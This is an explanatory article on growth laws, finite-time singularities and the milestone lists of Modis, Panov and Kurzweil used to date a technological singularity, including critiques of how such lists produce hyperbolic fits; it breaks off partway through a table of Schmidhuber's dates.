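# Models of accelerating change and the prediction of a technological singularity

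## Kinds of growth and meanings of "singularity"

Accelerating change is the idea that major developments in nature, society and technology have followed one another at ever shorter intervals. Microbes were almost the only life on Earth for well over two billion years. Animals have existed for roughly 600 million years, *Homo sapiens* for about 300,000, farming for about 10,000 and steam-powered industry for fewer than 300. Several researchers conclude from this record that cosmic, biological, cultural and technological history forms a single accelerating process, and that its pace follows a mathematical curve which, extended forward, points to a date in the 21st century. Many of them expect a technological singularity around that date, a hypothetical period in which technical change, usually driven by superhuman intelligence, transforms human affairs in ways that cannot be predicted.

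*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) takes this view, describing the singularity as a continuation of the "exponential and accelerating rise in complexity and capability" that began with evolution, rather than something new in kind. A footnote sets aside the question of whether such growth continues without limit, levels off or passes through a series of S-shaped curves. Predicting a date requires answering that question, because only some kinds of growth lead to a date, and exponential growth, taken literally, is not one of them.

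The idea is more than a century old. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, counts the American historian Henry Adams, writing in 1904, among those who sought one law of nature behind all acceleration. The word "singularity" came from the mathematician John von Neumann. His colleague Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, recalled a conversation about technical progress so fast that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at intellectual work could also design better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". In 1977 the astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the history of the universe with his Cosmic Calendar, which scales it to one year and places all of recorded history in the last seconds of December. The mathematician and science-fiction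 writer Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, linked von Neumann's word to superhuman intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil then proposed a "law of accelerating returns" covering both life and technology, and plotted milestones from both on one graph. Historians such as David Christian meanwhile developed Big History, a field that treats everything from the Big Bang to the present as one story.

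### Three laws of growth

A quantity N grows exponentially if it gains the same percentage every year. The differential equation, which gives the speed of change at each moment, is

dN/dt = aN, with the solution N = N₀e^(at),

where N₀ is the starting value and a the growth rate. The doubling time never changes. At 2% a year it is about 35 years, whether N stands at one or at one billion. N eventually passes any level one cares to name, but on every particular date it is finite.

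In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate itself rises in step with N, so that a population twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms:

dN/dt = N²/C, with the solution N = C/(t* − t).

Here C is a constant and t* a calendar date. As t approaches t*, the denominator shrinks to nothing and N becomes infinite.

Logistic growth, the S-curve, has a ceiling K:

dN/dt = aN(1 − N/K), with the solution N = K/(1 + (K/N₀ − 1)e^(−at)).

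The braking term is present from the start but has little noticeable effect while N is small, when the bracket in the differential equation is close to one and growth is nearly exponential. The inflection point is at N = K/2, after which each year adds less than the year before. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg applies the equation to knowledge: if the number of useful facts in the universe is finite, new ones become harder to find as more are discovered.

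In the table below, all three curves start at 1 and initially grow at 2% a year. The hyperbola's singular date is year 50, and the logistic curve's ceiling is 5.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.59 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 5.00 | 2.02 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50.0 | 2.30 |
| 50 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.33 |
| 100 | 7.39 | no meaningful value | 3.76 |
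| 200 | 54.6 | no meaningful value | 4.87 |

After ten years the exponential, logistic and hyperbolic values are within 3% of one another. Estimates of ancient populations are much less precise than that, so a short stretch of early data is not enough to tell which law the growth follows. Even in year 40 the exponential and logistic curves are only about 10% apart, although the exponential will keep growing forever and the logistic curve is near its inflection point. The hyperbola is easier to distinguish, but most of its growth comes at the very end. It takes 25 years to double once, then goes from 10 to infinity in the last five years before year 50. After that its formula gives negative numbers, which are meaningless for a population or an economy.

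### The finite-time singularity

One equation covers both the exponential and the hyperbolic case:

dN/dt = aN^(1+k).

With k = 0 it is the exponential law, and with k = 1 the hyperbolic one. To solve it for k above zero, collect the terms in N on one side and integrate from the starting value N₀. The result is

N^(−k) = N₀^(−k) − kat.

The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at

t* = 1/(kaN₀^k),

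counted from the start. When N^(−k) is zero, N is infinite. This is a finite-time singularity, a date at which the solution of a growth equation becomes infinite, and it exists for every positive k, however small. With k = 0 the same integration gives ln N = ln N₀ + at, and no finite t makes that infinite.

Doubling times help explain the result. Each doubling takes 1/2^k times as long as the one before. For k = 1 and an initial rate of 2%, the doublings take 25 years, then 12.5, then 6.25, and the infinite series adds up to 50 years. The total is finite for any k above zero because the fraction is below one, but it has no bound for k = 0 because every doubling takes equally long.

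The time until the singularity depends heavily on k. If growth starts at 2% a year, the singularity is 50 years away with k = 1, 100 years with k = 0.5, 500 with k = 0.1 and 5,000 with k = 0.01. A forecaster who knows only that growth has been somewhat faster than exponential therefore knows very little about when the singularity would come. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) study a version of the equation in which progress comes in random jumps. They prove that if values of the exponent right down to zero remain possible, the average waiting time is infinite, even though an explosion is certain for each positive value.

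The equation also assumes that the growth rate depends on a power of N. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that growth can be faster than any exponential and still have no singular date. His example is dN/dt = N log N. Its solution is a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially but N is finite at every date. Kurzweil preferred this form. In a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, he found it hard to see how infinite knowledge could come from a finite world.

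Ord's other objection concerns time lags. Feedback works in rounds, as when people grow up and have children, or engineers build a machine and then use it to design the next. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so N cannot become infinite. A singularity requires rounds that shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite span. Li and colleagues reach the same result for equations with a fixed delay. Since real processes have delays, the infinity looks like a by-product of treating growth as continuous. Ord notes that a hyperbola may still describe growth very well over a large range before it fails.

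### Recognising the curves on graph paper

On ordinary axes, exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth all look at first like a low line that turns upward. They are easier to tell apart on a semi-logarithmic plot, whose vertical axis gives equal space to equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth becomes a straight line because the quantity grows by the same percentage over equal periods. Hyperbolic growth still curves upward and becomes vertical at t*. Logistic growth starts out straight, then flattens out toward its ceiling.

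Double-logarithmic paper also has a logarithmic scale on the horizontal axis, which normally shows the number of years remaining before t*. Taking logarithms of the hyperbolic solution gives log N = log C − log(t* − t), which is a straight line. Other positive values of k also give a straight line, with a slope of 1/k. An exponential curve flattens out as t* approaches. In the example above, the exponential grows by less than 10% between five years and half a year before t*, while the hyperbola grows tenfold.

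*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) plots the value of the world's annual economic output since 10,000 BCE on all of these axes. On the semi-logarithmic graph, the points curve well away from the best-fitting straight line. They follow a straight line closely when output is plotted against the number of years before 2047 on double-logarithmic axes. If extended, that line reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046.

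Such a graph should be read with caution, because whoever draws it must choose t* first. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, tried to fit the date and the exponent together and found many combinations that matched the data almost equally well. They then fixed the date at 2030, 2040 and 2050. All three dates captured the recent acceleration of world population, though the later ones fit recent figures better and early figures worse. A straight line on a double-logarithmic graph is therefore fair evidence for the type of growth but poor evidence for the date. The axis also gives the period from 10,000 to 1,000 years before t* the same width as the period from 100 to 10 years before it, so an error of a few centuries in an ancient date hardly shows.

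Plotting the percentage growth rate against N avoids having to choose t*. The points should then lie on a horizontal line for exponential growth, a rising line for hyperbolic growth and a falling line for logistic growth. The growth rates are noisy, however, because each is calculated from the difference between two estimates and is affected by the errors in both.

### What the word can mean

Sandberg found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature, ranging from infinite progress to the moment when growth begins to slow. Much of the confusion in the debate arises because writers switch between three senses of the term: a point where an equation reaches infinity, a point beyond which the future cannot be predicted, and the arrival of superhuman intelligence.

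In the growth laws, the singularity is the time t* at which the modelled quantity becomes infinite. Hardly anyone takes this infinity as a forecast. Ord doubts that anyone who works with these models expects the real quantity to become infinite, and Johansen and Sornette call singularities idealisations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Physicists similarly treat infinities in their own equations as signs that a theory no longer applies.

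A horizon of prediction is a limit on what people can foresee. Vinge described the singularity as a point at which "our models must be discarded", and reported that science-fiction writers already felt an opaque wall across the future. He placed superhuman intelligence behind that wall and called it the essence of the singularity, whereas he thought von Neumann had still been speaking of ordinary progress. Vinge based his predicted date, between 2005 and 2030, largely on the trend in computer hardware rather than on a curve through the history of life.

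An infinity in a fitted curve does not imply a horizon or a superhuman mind. The N in the equation can stand for people, dollars or milestones. Any such quantity reaches infinity at t* if k is positive, and nothing in the derivation refers to intelligence. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population that reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. In October 2026, a month before that date, Li and colleagues noted that the population was still finite. The model had failed decades earlier. Roodman notes that the growth rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved. Growth slowed because birth rates fell, and demographers continued to make forecasts.

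The other two senses of "singularity" don't require an infinity either. Sandberg describes a simple case in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises linearly, so machines eventually surpass humans without any acceleration. He also cites a model of market prices in which small errors about the present grow so quickly that forecasts become useless beyond a certain point, even without runaway growth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom mentions the historical sequence of ever faster growth in *Past developments and present capabilities*, the opening chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, but he puts little weight on it and builds his case for superintelligence on other grounds.

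Defenders of the long curve can correctly predict that the trend must break before t*, since the infinity cannot happen, but a slowdown would fulfil that prediction as well as a leap would. Sandberg concludes that historical data on the pace of change can probably neither support nor dispute a horizon of prediction or an intelligence explosion.

In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that three claims support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. The claims are that change accelerates, that superhuman minds would make the future strange, and that intelligence can improve itself. For example, someone who extends today's computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, assumes that the future remains predictable and that those machines do not speed up the trend.

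### Eden's analysis

Eden, Steinhart and colleagues had earlier described the technological singularity as an event or phase that would radically change civilisation before the middle of the 21st century. In his 2016 report, Eden argued that every careful account of the singularity combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration is growth in some measured quantity, but authors choose very different quantities, including computing power per dollar, economic output, the energy flowing through each gram of a system and the timing of evolutionary milestones. Discontinuity is a turning point in human history, which Eden compares to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary beyond which an outside observer can see nothing. Superintelligence refers to minds, either machines or enhanced humans, so capable that ordinary measures such as IQ lose their meaning.

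Not every careful account fits this scheme. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis places the singularity at the inflection point of a large S-curve, where change is fastest, and that requires neither a break nor a superhuman mind. The scheme still works well for sorting evidence. A curve fitted to history bears directly on acceleration. It bears on discontinuity only if the growth is of a kind that has a singular date, and then only in the region where the equation stops being reliable. It has no direct bearing on superintelligence.

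An author can accept some parts of the singularity idea and reject others. Eden's example is the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, who uses energy flow to measure the rise of complexity from galaxies to aircraft. Chaisson accepts the acceleration and expects something beyond human intelligence, but rejects the discontinuity. On a cosmic scale, he sees no reason to think the next step "any more important than the past emergence of increasingly intricate complex systems".

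## How lists of evolutionary milestones yield a date

The longest curves in this debate begin billions of years before there was any human population or economic output to measure. They show the pace of change by the intervals between major events, such as the origin of life, the first farms and the steam engine.

To turn such events into a forecast, a researcher chooses the milestones, dates them and calculates the interval between each one and the next. Dividing 1 by the interval in years gives the milestone rate, the number of milestones per year, which some authors call the "macrodevelopment rate". The researcher then fits a curve to the rates and, if the curve has a singular date, reads it off. Choosing and dating the milestones requires historical judgement, and the other steps are arithmetic.

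### The lists of Modis and Panov

Most of the published dates go back to two lists. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) tried to measure complexity, which has no agreed unit. He looked for turning points of equal importance, so that he could infer how fast complexity was growing from their spacing alone. He gathered thirteen sets of such milestones from scientific sources.

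Kurzweil used Modis's milestones in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), but left out the Big Bang and began with the Milky Way, which left 27. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev 2018) reprints them with their dates, counted back from the year 2000. They include the origin of life 4 billion years ago, the first multicellular life 1 billion years ago, the first mammals 210 million years ago and the split between chimpanzees and humans 5.1 million years ago. The last is the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, 5 years before 2000. Many entries combine several events. One gives the Cambrian explosion, the first trees and the first reptiles a single date of 430 million years ago, although the earliest and latest of these are more than 200 million years apart.

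Modis dates the invention of agriculture to 11,000 years ago and the next milestone, which covers the wheel, writing and the first large civilisations, to 4,907 years ago. The interval is 6,093 years, so the rate at the start of farming was 1/6,093, or about 0.00016 milestones a year. The Industrial Revolution began 225 years ago and the next milestone, which covers modern physics, radio and the car, came 100 years ago. That interval is 125 years, which gives a rate of 0.008 milestones a year. By this measure, change was about 49 times faster at the Industrial Revolution than at the start of farming.

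The physicist Alexander Panov drew up the other list in Moscow. It contains 20 "biospheric revolutions", numbered from 0 to 19. Panov argues in *Post-singular Evolution and Post-singular Civilizations* that each revolution grows out of a crisis in evolution and overcomes it. Number 1, for example, is the oxygen crisis of 1.5 billion years ago, when bacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which poisoned much of the existing microbial life, and organisms with more complex cells took over. The extinction of the dinosaurs is number 4, and the start of farming is number 12. The list ends with steam and the telegraph in the 1830s, the information revolution in 1950, and the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991.

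For the human part of his list, Panov relied on the periods of the historian Igor Diakonov and the physicist Sergei Kapitza. In *Scaling law of the biological evolution* (2005), he admits that there is "no exact method to select biospheric revolutions" and offers the list as a hypothesis. He adds that each date could safely move by up to 30% of its distance from the present, which is more than a billion years for the origin of life and about 16 years for the information revolution.

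### Panov's formula

Panov did not need the milestone rate to find his date. He noticed that each phase was shorter than the one before by roughly the same factor, and wrote the ideal sequence as

t_n = t* − T/α^n.

Here t_n is the date of revolution n, T is the length of the whole process, α is the acceleration factor and t* is the singular date. The time left before t* is T/α^n, which shrinks by a factor of α at every step.

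Panov's best values were α = 2.67 ± 0.15 and t* = 2004 ± 15. With these values and T rounded to 4 billion years, the formula gives the following dates.

| n | Revolution | Time before 2004 by the formula | Date in Panov's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Origin of life | 4 billion years | 4 billion years ago |
| 1 | Oxygen crisis | 1.5 billion years | 1.5 billion years ago |
| 2 | Cambrian explosion | 561 million years | 570 million years ago |
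| 3 | Rise of the reptiles | 210 million years | 235 million years ago |
| 16 | Printing and manufacture | 600 years (1404) | 1500 |
| 17 | Steam and electricity | 225 years (1779) | 1830 |
| 18 | Information revolution | 84 years (1920) | 1950 |

The first interval is 2.5 billion years, the second about 940 million and the third about 350 million. The infinite series of intervals adds up to exactly 4 billion years, so the sequence ends in 2004. Milestone 20 would fall in 1992 and milestone 21 at the end of 1999, and infinitely many more would follow in the next four years or so.

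The middle of the list fits less well. With T at 4 billion, the formula puts the start of farming about 30,000 years before 2004, roughly three times too early. Panov treated T as a third adjustable number, along with α and t*, and a somewhat smaller T brings the middle closer. To find all three he rewrote the formula with logarithms:

log(t* − t_n) = log T − n log α.

If t* is right, the logarithm of the time left falls by the same amount at every revolution, so the points form a straight line when plotted against n. The best t* is the one that brings the points closest to a straight line. This choice matters only for the latest milestones. Moving t* from 2004 to 2024 lengthens the time left after the start of farming by about 0.2%, but it lengthens the time left after the information revolution from 54 years to 74. The predicted date therefore depends largely on a few modern events, even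 though the acceleration factor is estimated from four billion years of history.

Panov called the formula a description of facts and "not a theory of evolution", and warned against using it for serious predictions of the distant future or past. He still extended it into the past as a basis for speculation. If the chemical evolution that led to life belongs to the same sequence, it should have lasted longer than the 2.5 billion years that followed the origin of life, and he estimated 5 to 7 billion. The Earth is too young for that, and by the estimate he cites, the chemistry that preceded life on Earth took less than 200 million years. Panov suggested that the process began on older planets and that its products travelled through space to Earth. A simpler explanation is that the sequence does not extend back before the events to which he fitted it, which would also give less reason to extend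 it into the future.

A second date, 2064, has been given for human history alone. Korotayev's 2017 slides, *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, list it for the period since the Middle Palaeolithic, next to Panov's formula, without saying who calculated it. Izmailov and Poizner had already attributed it to Diakonov in a 2012 Russian article, *The Complexity of Social Ties and the Diakonov–Vinge Singularity*, citing a book that Panov published in 2008. Diakonov divided history into eight phases of shrinking length and wrote of a "singularity of history". But according to Panov's earlier paper, he gave no explicit acceleration factor and expected the singularity only at some point in the near future, so Panov most likely calculated 2064 from Diakonov's phases.

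The two results, whoever calculated them, are hard to reconcile with a single law. The eight phases make up the human part of Panov's list, so if one sequence governed the whole list, they should give the same date as the whole. The dates are 60 years apart, which is four times the margin of error that Panov gave for the first date.

### Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity"

Kurzweil plotted his milestones in a graph he called "Countdown to Singularity". The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time from that event to the next. His book contains three versions of the graph, and the one headed "Canonical Milestones" uses Modis's list. Both of its axes are logarithmic, and the points descend along an almost straight line, from intervals of billions of years to intervals of decades.

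In this graph, the interval between milestones is roughly proportional to the time left, so the milestone rate is roughly proportional to one divided by the time left, which is a hyperbola. Kurzweil called this pattern exponential, and he has said that the rate of "paradigm shifts", his name for milestones, doubles about every ten years. But exponential growth would give a curve on double-logarithmic axes, not a straight line.

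Korotayev found it puzzling that Kurzweil had not recognized the curve as hyperbolic. A few pages after the countdown graph, Kurzweil's book illustrates a mathematical singularity with the curve y = k/x, and converting the countdown intervals into rates gives a curve of the same shape. The mistake matters because Kurzweil's well-known forecast of 2045 cannot come from this graph if the curve is exponential. Korotayev also notes that Kurzweil never formally extended the line to find a date.

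Korotayev fitted a hyperbola and an exponential curve to the rates from Modis's list and compared their R², a measure of fit that is 1 when a curve passes through every point. The hyperbola scored 0.999 and the exponential 0.2755. The best-fitting exponential has a doubling time of roughly 700 million years and gives a present rate of about one milestone in 140,000 years, which is far too low for a list with five milestones in the last 600 years.

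Kurzweil's ten-year doubling time nevertheless fits the recent part of the curve reasonably well. On a hyperbola, each doubling takes half the time remaining before the singular date, t*. If t* is 2029, the doubling time was 100 years in 1829, 50 years in 1929 and 10 years in 2009. Kurzweil's mistake was to treat the doubling time at one moment as permanent. Korotayev's comparison is also limited, because a single exponential over 10 billion years is a weak alternative to the hyperbola. The comparison did not test, and so does not rule out, several exponentials in succession or Kurzweil's preferred double exponential, neither of which has a singular date.

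### Korotayev's two hyperbolas

Korotayev put both lists through the same procedure. He inverted the intervals, assigned each rate to the milestone at the start of its interval, and looked for the curve of the form C/(t* − t)^β with the smallest errors. The exponent β came out at 1.003 for Modis's list and 1.01 for Panov's. Since both are so close to 1, he dropped them and kept two simple hyperbolas for the milestone rate y:

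y = 2.054/(2029 − t) for Modis's list, with an R² of 0.9989, and

y = 1.886/(2027 − t) for Panov's, with an R² of 0.9991.

The first equation means that the wait for the next milestone is always a little under half the time left until 2029. By this rule, milestones came roughly once a century in 1829, when 200 years were left. Two thousand years before 2029 they came roughly once every thousand years, and two billion years before 2029, roughly once every billion years. The table compares the rule with some of the intervals in Modis's list.

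| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone | Years by the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First complex cells | 2 billion | 1 billion | 974 million |
| First mammals, birds and dinosaurs | 210 million | 71 million | 102 million |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.65 million | 1.07 million |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,093 | 5,370 |
| Industrial Revolution | 225 | 125 | 124 |
| Modern physics, radio, cars | 100 | 50 | 63 |
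| Structure of DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 38 |

This is a good match for such a simple equation, but it is looser than an R² of 0.9989 might suggest. The equation misses the intervals after the first mammals and the first stone tools by between a third and a half. Such misses hardly lower R², because Korotayev's method uses the logarithms of the rates, which span eight powers of ten. An R² so close to 1 shows that the hyperbola gets the order of magnitude right throughout, but not that it can date an event to within a few years.

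The hyperbola and Panov's formula express the same law in different ways. In Panov's sequence, a share of 1 − 1/α of the remaining time passes before the next revolution. With α at 2.67, that is about 63%. The wait is therefore proportional to the time left, and the milestone rate is

y = [α/(α − 1)]/(t* − t), or about 1.6/(t* − t).

Korotayev's constant for the same list is 1.886 because the real milestones do not follow the ideal sequence exactly, and his procedure weights their deviations differently. The constant also depends on the date assigned to each rate. According to calculations by Alexey Fomin, which Korotayev reports, it would be closer to 1 if each rate were assigned to the middle of its interval instead of the start.

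This equivalence also explains why some authors call the pattern exponential and others call it hyperbolic. The intervals shrink by a constant factor from one milestone to the next, which looks exponential when they are plotted against the milestone's number. Because the milestones come faster and faster, the rate is hyperbolic when plotted against calendar time.

In these equations it is the rate of change that becomes infinite. If every milestone adds one unit of complexity, as Korotayev assumes here, total complexity n also grows without limit, but far more slowly:

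n = A − C ln(t* − t),

where A is a constant. With Panov's acceleration factor, each tenfold reduction in the time left adds only about 2.3 milestones. There would be 2.3 of them between a hundred years and ten years before t*, another 2.3 in the following nine years, and another 2.3 between the last year and the last five weeks. To reach infinity, events as important as the invention of farming would eventually have to come within hours of one another. Panov, too, reads the infinity only as a sign that the old law must give way to another, which he expects during the first half of this century.

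The hyperbola for Modis's list can also be checked against recent years. After the Internet in 1995, it gives further milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, treats AI as the latest milestone and ranks it with the Internet. AI could therefore be one of the four. A shortfall would fit Korotayev's view that the acceleration ended decades ago and that the singular date is a sign of a slowdown.

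### The argument from independent lists

Korotayev was at first skeptical of this approach. He has many complaints about how Modis and Panov chose, described and dated their milestones, and says that most historians react similarly to such lists. He changed his mind about the approach when the two sets of milestones, fitted in the same way, gave nearly the same equation.

Korotayev's case rests on the two lists having been compiled independently. Modis worked in Geneva and Panov in Moscow, and neither knew of the other's work at the time. Panov first presented his results in November 2003, a year after Modis's article came out, but read that article only in March 2018, when Korotayev sent it to him. Modis used works in English, including books on astronomy and human origins, a museum timeline and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Of Panov's 30 sources, 18 were by Russian scientists, 9 were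 Russian translations of Western works and 3 were in English. Modis's bibliography shares no sources with that of Panov's original Russian article. The English version of Panov's article cites four *Britannica* entries, so Korotayev used the dates from the Russian version to avoid any overlap.

The milestones differ too. Only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date in both lists. Both include the Cambrian explosion, but Modis dates it more than 100 million years later than Panov does. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match. For example, Modis includes the first flowering plants and the first orangutan, while Panov has nothing similar. Neither author had fitted the equation that Korotayev used, so neither could have adjusted his list to suit it. Yet the exponents differ by less than 0.01 and the singular dates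 by two years. Korotayev takes this as evidence of a real regularity in the history of life and society. He finds further support in the curve for world population, which has almost the same form and date.

Some writers cite the Australian economist Graeme Snooks as a third source for the date. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, wrote that Australian, Russian and American researchers had independently calculated a global turning point near the middle of the century. Korotayev points out that Snooks never calculated a date for the singularity, Kurzweil never formally extrapolated his graph, and Panov's result was 2004.

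Panov credits Snooks with finding, in 1996, an acceleration factor of 3 for the growth of life through biological and technological change. This is close to Panov's own 2.67, and Kapitza reached 2.5 to 3 for human evolution in the same year. Snooks explained the acceleration with a theory in which each stage of genetic or technical change produces the inputs for the next. His work is independent evidence for acceleration, but not for a singular date. In a 2020 collection on the subject, he argued that the long-run trend is exponential and not hyperbolic, according to *Fresh Look at the Global History*, Harper's (2020) review of the book.

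The agreement between the two hyperbolas is less striking beside the other results for the same material.

| Milestones | Calculation | Singular date |
|---|---|---|
| Panov's list | Panov's formula | 2004 ± 15 |
| Diakonov's phases of human history | Panov's formula | 2064 |
| Panov's list | Korotayev's hyperbola | 2027 |
| Modis's list | Korotayev's hyperbola | 2029 |

In this comparison, the date depended more on the method than on the list. Two methods applied to the same list gave dates 23 years apart, which is more than Panov's margin of error, while two lists analyzed with the same method gave dates two years apart. Other authors' dates are further away. Sergey Grinchenko, using his own series and method, found a singularity in 1981. A contributor to the 2020 collection who accepts the hyperbolic pattern but questions its pace near the end arrived at 3930.

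The two hyperbolas give such similar dates because the lists agree best about the late 20th century, which largely determines t*. Their biggest differences are in the remote past, which has almost no influence on it. Both lists have a milestone in 1950, and the next comes in 1995 for Modis and in 1991 for Panov. Panov's last interval alone is enough to reproduce Korotayev's result, since 41 years times 1.886 is 77 years, which added to 1950 gives 2027. If Panov's list had ended with an event in 2001 instead of the collapse of the communist bloc, the same calculation would have given 2046. Korotayev attributes the near-identical dates for milestones and population largely to coincidence.

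The exponents are harder to dismiss because they depend on the whole length of both lists, including the long stretches where Modis and Panov chose different events. An exponent close to 1 means that, from the first cells to the transistor, the interval after a milestone is roughly proportional to the time left before the singular date. Modis and Panov shared no sources, but both their lists show this pattern. Anyone who rejects the singular date still has to explain the pattern, either by something in history or, as critics propose, by the way people choose and remember milestones.

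## Whether the milestone pattern comes from history or from the method

In both Modis's and Panov's lists, the wait for the next milestone is roughly proportional to the time left before a date near the present. This pattern would appear if change really accelerated, but also if people tended to choose events evenly along a logarithmic timeline, where the period from 10 to 100 years ago gets as much space as the period from 100 to 1,000 years ago.

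### What an evenly thinning list implies

Suppose an author picks events from 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago. The intervals are 500, 250 and 125 years, each half the age of the event that opens it. The milestone rate is therefore 1/500 per year at the first event and 1/250 at the second, or 2/x at an event x years ago. This is a hyperbola, and it follows from the spacing, whatever the events were.

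Any other constant ratio has the same effect. If each event is α times as old as the next, the interval after an event of age x is x − x/α, and the milestone rate has the same form as in Panov's sequence:

y = k/x, with k = α/(α − 1).

The rate becomes infinite at x = 0, so the singular date is the year the author counts from. A blogger derived this proportionality in *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) and argued that list makers space their events this way because they want to cover a very long time and include recent events that matter to their readers. A linear timeline would squeeze those recent events into a single point, so a logarithmic one is the natural choice.

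The constant k depends only on the number of entries and the ages of the first and last. Modis's list has 27 entries, so 26 intervals, and runs from 10 billion years to 5 years before 2000. The first age is 2 billion times the last, and the 26th root of 2 billion is 2.28. An evenly spaced list of that length and span has α = 2.28 and k = 1.78. If ages are counted from Korotayev's singular date of 2029 instead of 2000, the last entry is 34 years old, which gives α = 2.12 and k = 1.90.

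Korotayev obtained 2.054 by fitting a curve to all the dates. Part of the small difference comes from the exponent of 1.003 that he fitted at the same time. With an exponent of exactly 1, his constant would be about 1.97. The rest comes from uneven spacing, which raises the constant in a logarithmic fit. For Panov's 20 entries, the list's length and span alone give about 1.6, while the fitted value is 1.886.

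A perfectly even list would put the singular date at the present, which for Modis was 2000. The fit gives 2029 because his list becomes sparse at the end. At its average spacing, the list would have entries roughly 50, 22, 10 and 4 years before 2000, but it has only two, at 50 and 5 years. The long last interval makes the acceleration look less advanced, which moves the singular date later.

### Why the fit looks so good

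The R² of 0.999 is less impressive than it would be if the rates and dates were measured separately. The rates are calculated from the dates, which leaves the points little room to stray from a straight line. The interval after an event cannot be longer than the event's age, because the next event has to come before the present. On a graph of intervals against ages, no point can therefore lie above the diagonal, where the interval equals the age. Few points can lie far below it either, because the 26 intervals have to cover the whole period from the origin of the Milky Way to the Internet, and long intervals must make up for any very short ones.

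The enormous range of the rates also keeps R² high. If every rate in Modis's list were wrong by a factor of two, some too high and some too low, R² would still be about 0.985. Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006), a blog post about Kurzweil's graph, calls such charts "extraordinarily forgiving", because doubling or halving a value barely moves its point.

If 27 events fell at random on a logarithmic timeline of the same length, the hyperbola would still fit them with an R² of about 0.96 on average. Modis's list fits the curve more closely. Its rates typically differ from the curve by about 20%, while those of a random list would differ by nearly a factor of three. His milestones are therefore much more evenly spaced on that timeline than chance would make them. This regularity could be a law of history, or it could come from the way he turns events into milestones.

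Modis himself warns against trusting correlations. He points out in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that a nearly vertical line and a nearly horizontal one correlate perfectly, though neither describes the other well. He prefers the chi-square test, which weighs each point's distance from the curve against that point's uncertainty. Kurzweil had accepted an exponential curve for the output of the United States because its R² was close to 1, but Modis found that an S-curve fitted three times better by chi-square. However, the test needs a realistic error for every point, and milestones rarely have one. In his 2025 study, Modis bases his errors on how widely the events in each cluster are spread, and does not try to estimate systematic errors, such as a preference for recent events.

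### How events get onto a list

Old events are harder to tell apart than recent ones. Panov allowed for errors in his dates of up to 30% of an event's age. With errors that large, two events from about 2 billion years ago would need to be some 600 million years apart for us to be sure which came first, while 30 years would be enough for events a century old. The shortest interval a list can show would then be proportional to age, which is the pattern the hyperbola describes. Modern dating is usually more precise than Panov allowed for, but it is also less precise for older events, and much of the evidence from the distant past has disappeared.

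Authors also tend to choose milestones along the line of descent that leads to humans. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) drew one version of his graph from events he chose himself, including the appearance of the primates, the ape superfamily, the hominid family, the genus *Homo*, *Homo sapiens* and *Homo sapiens sapiens*. Each of these groups lies inside the one before and is therefore younger. Tracing any living species, such as the honeybee, through ever smaller groups would also produce a series that moves towards the present.

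Merging events also makes the pattern more even. For his 2025 study, Modis gathered 128 events since the domestication of fire and sorted them into time bins that grow geometrically wider towards the past. He then treated each peak in the histogram as one milestone, which left 14. Such bins separate two recent events a century apart but count two ancient events thousands of years apart as one. One milestone combines 19 events, including the First World War, and has an average date of 1896. Splitting it would make the rate of change around 1900 many times higher.

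Merging is reasonable, since different sources give different dates for the same event. But peaks in a histogram cannot be much closer together than the width of its bins, and if every period has plenty of events to choose from, the peaks will not be much further apart either. Geometric bins therefore favour milestones that are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Modis says he took the same approach in his 2002 study, the source of the list that Kurzweil and Korotayev used.

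### Memory and the convergence of history

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2006) finds that the subjects of the main chapters in history books come at intervals that halve each time, converging on 2040, a date he calls Omega. He measures time in 80-year lifetimes before Omega, and the error in each date is not much more than 10%. The table gives part of his list.

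| Lifetimes before 2040 | Approximate date | Development |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 39,000 BCE | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 128 | 8200 BCE | Agriculture |
| 64 | 3100 BCE | Writing and the first high civilisations |
| 32 | 500 BCE | Greek democracy and science |
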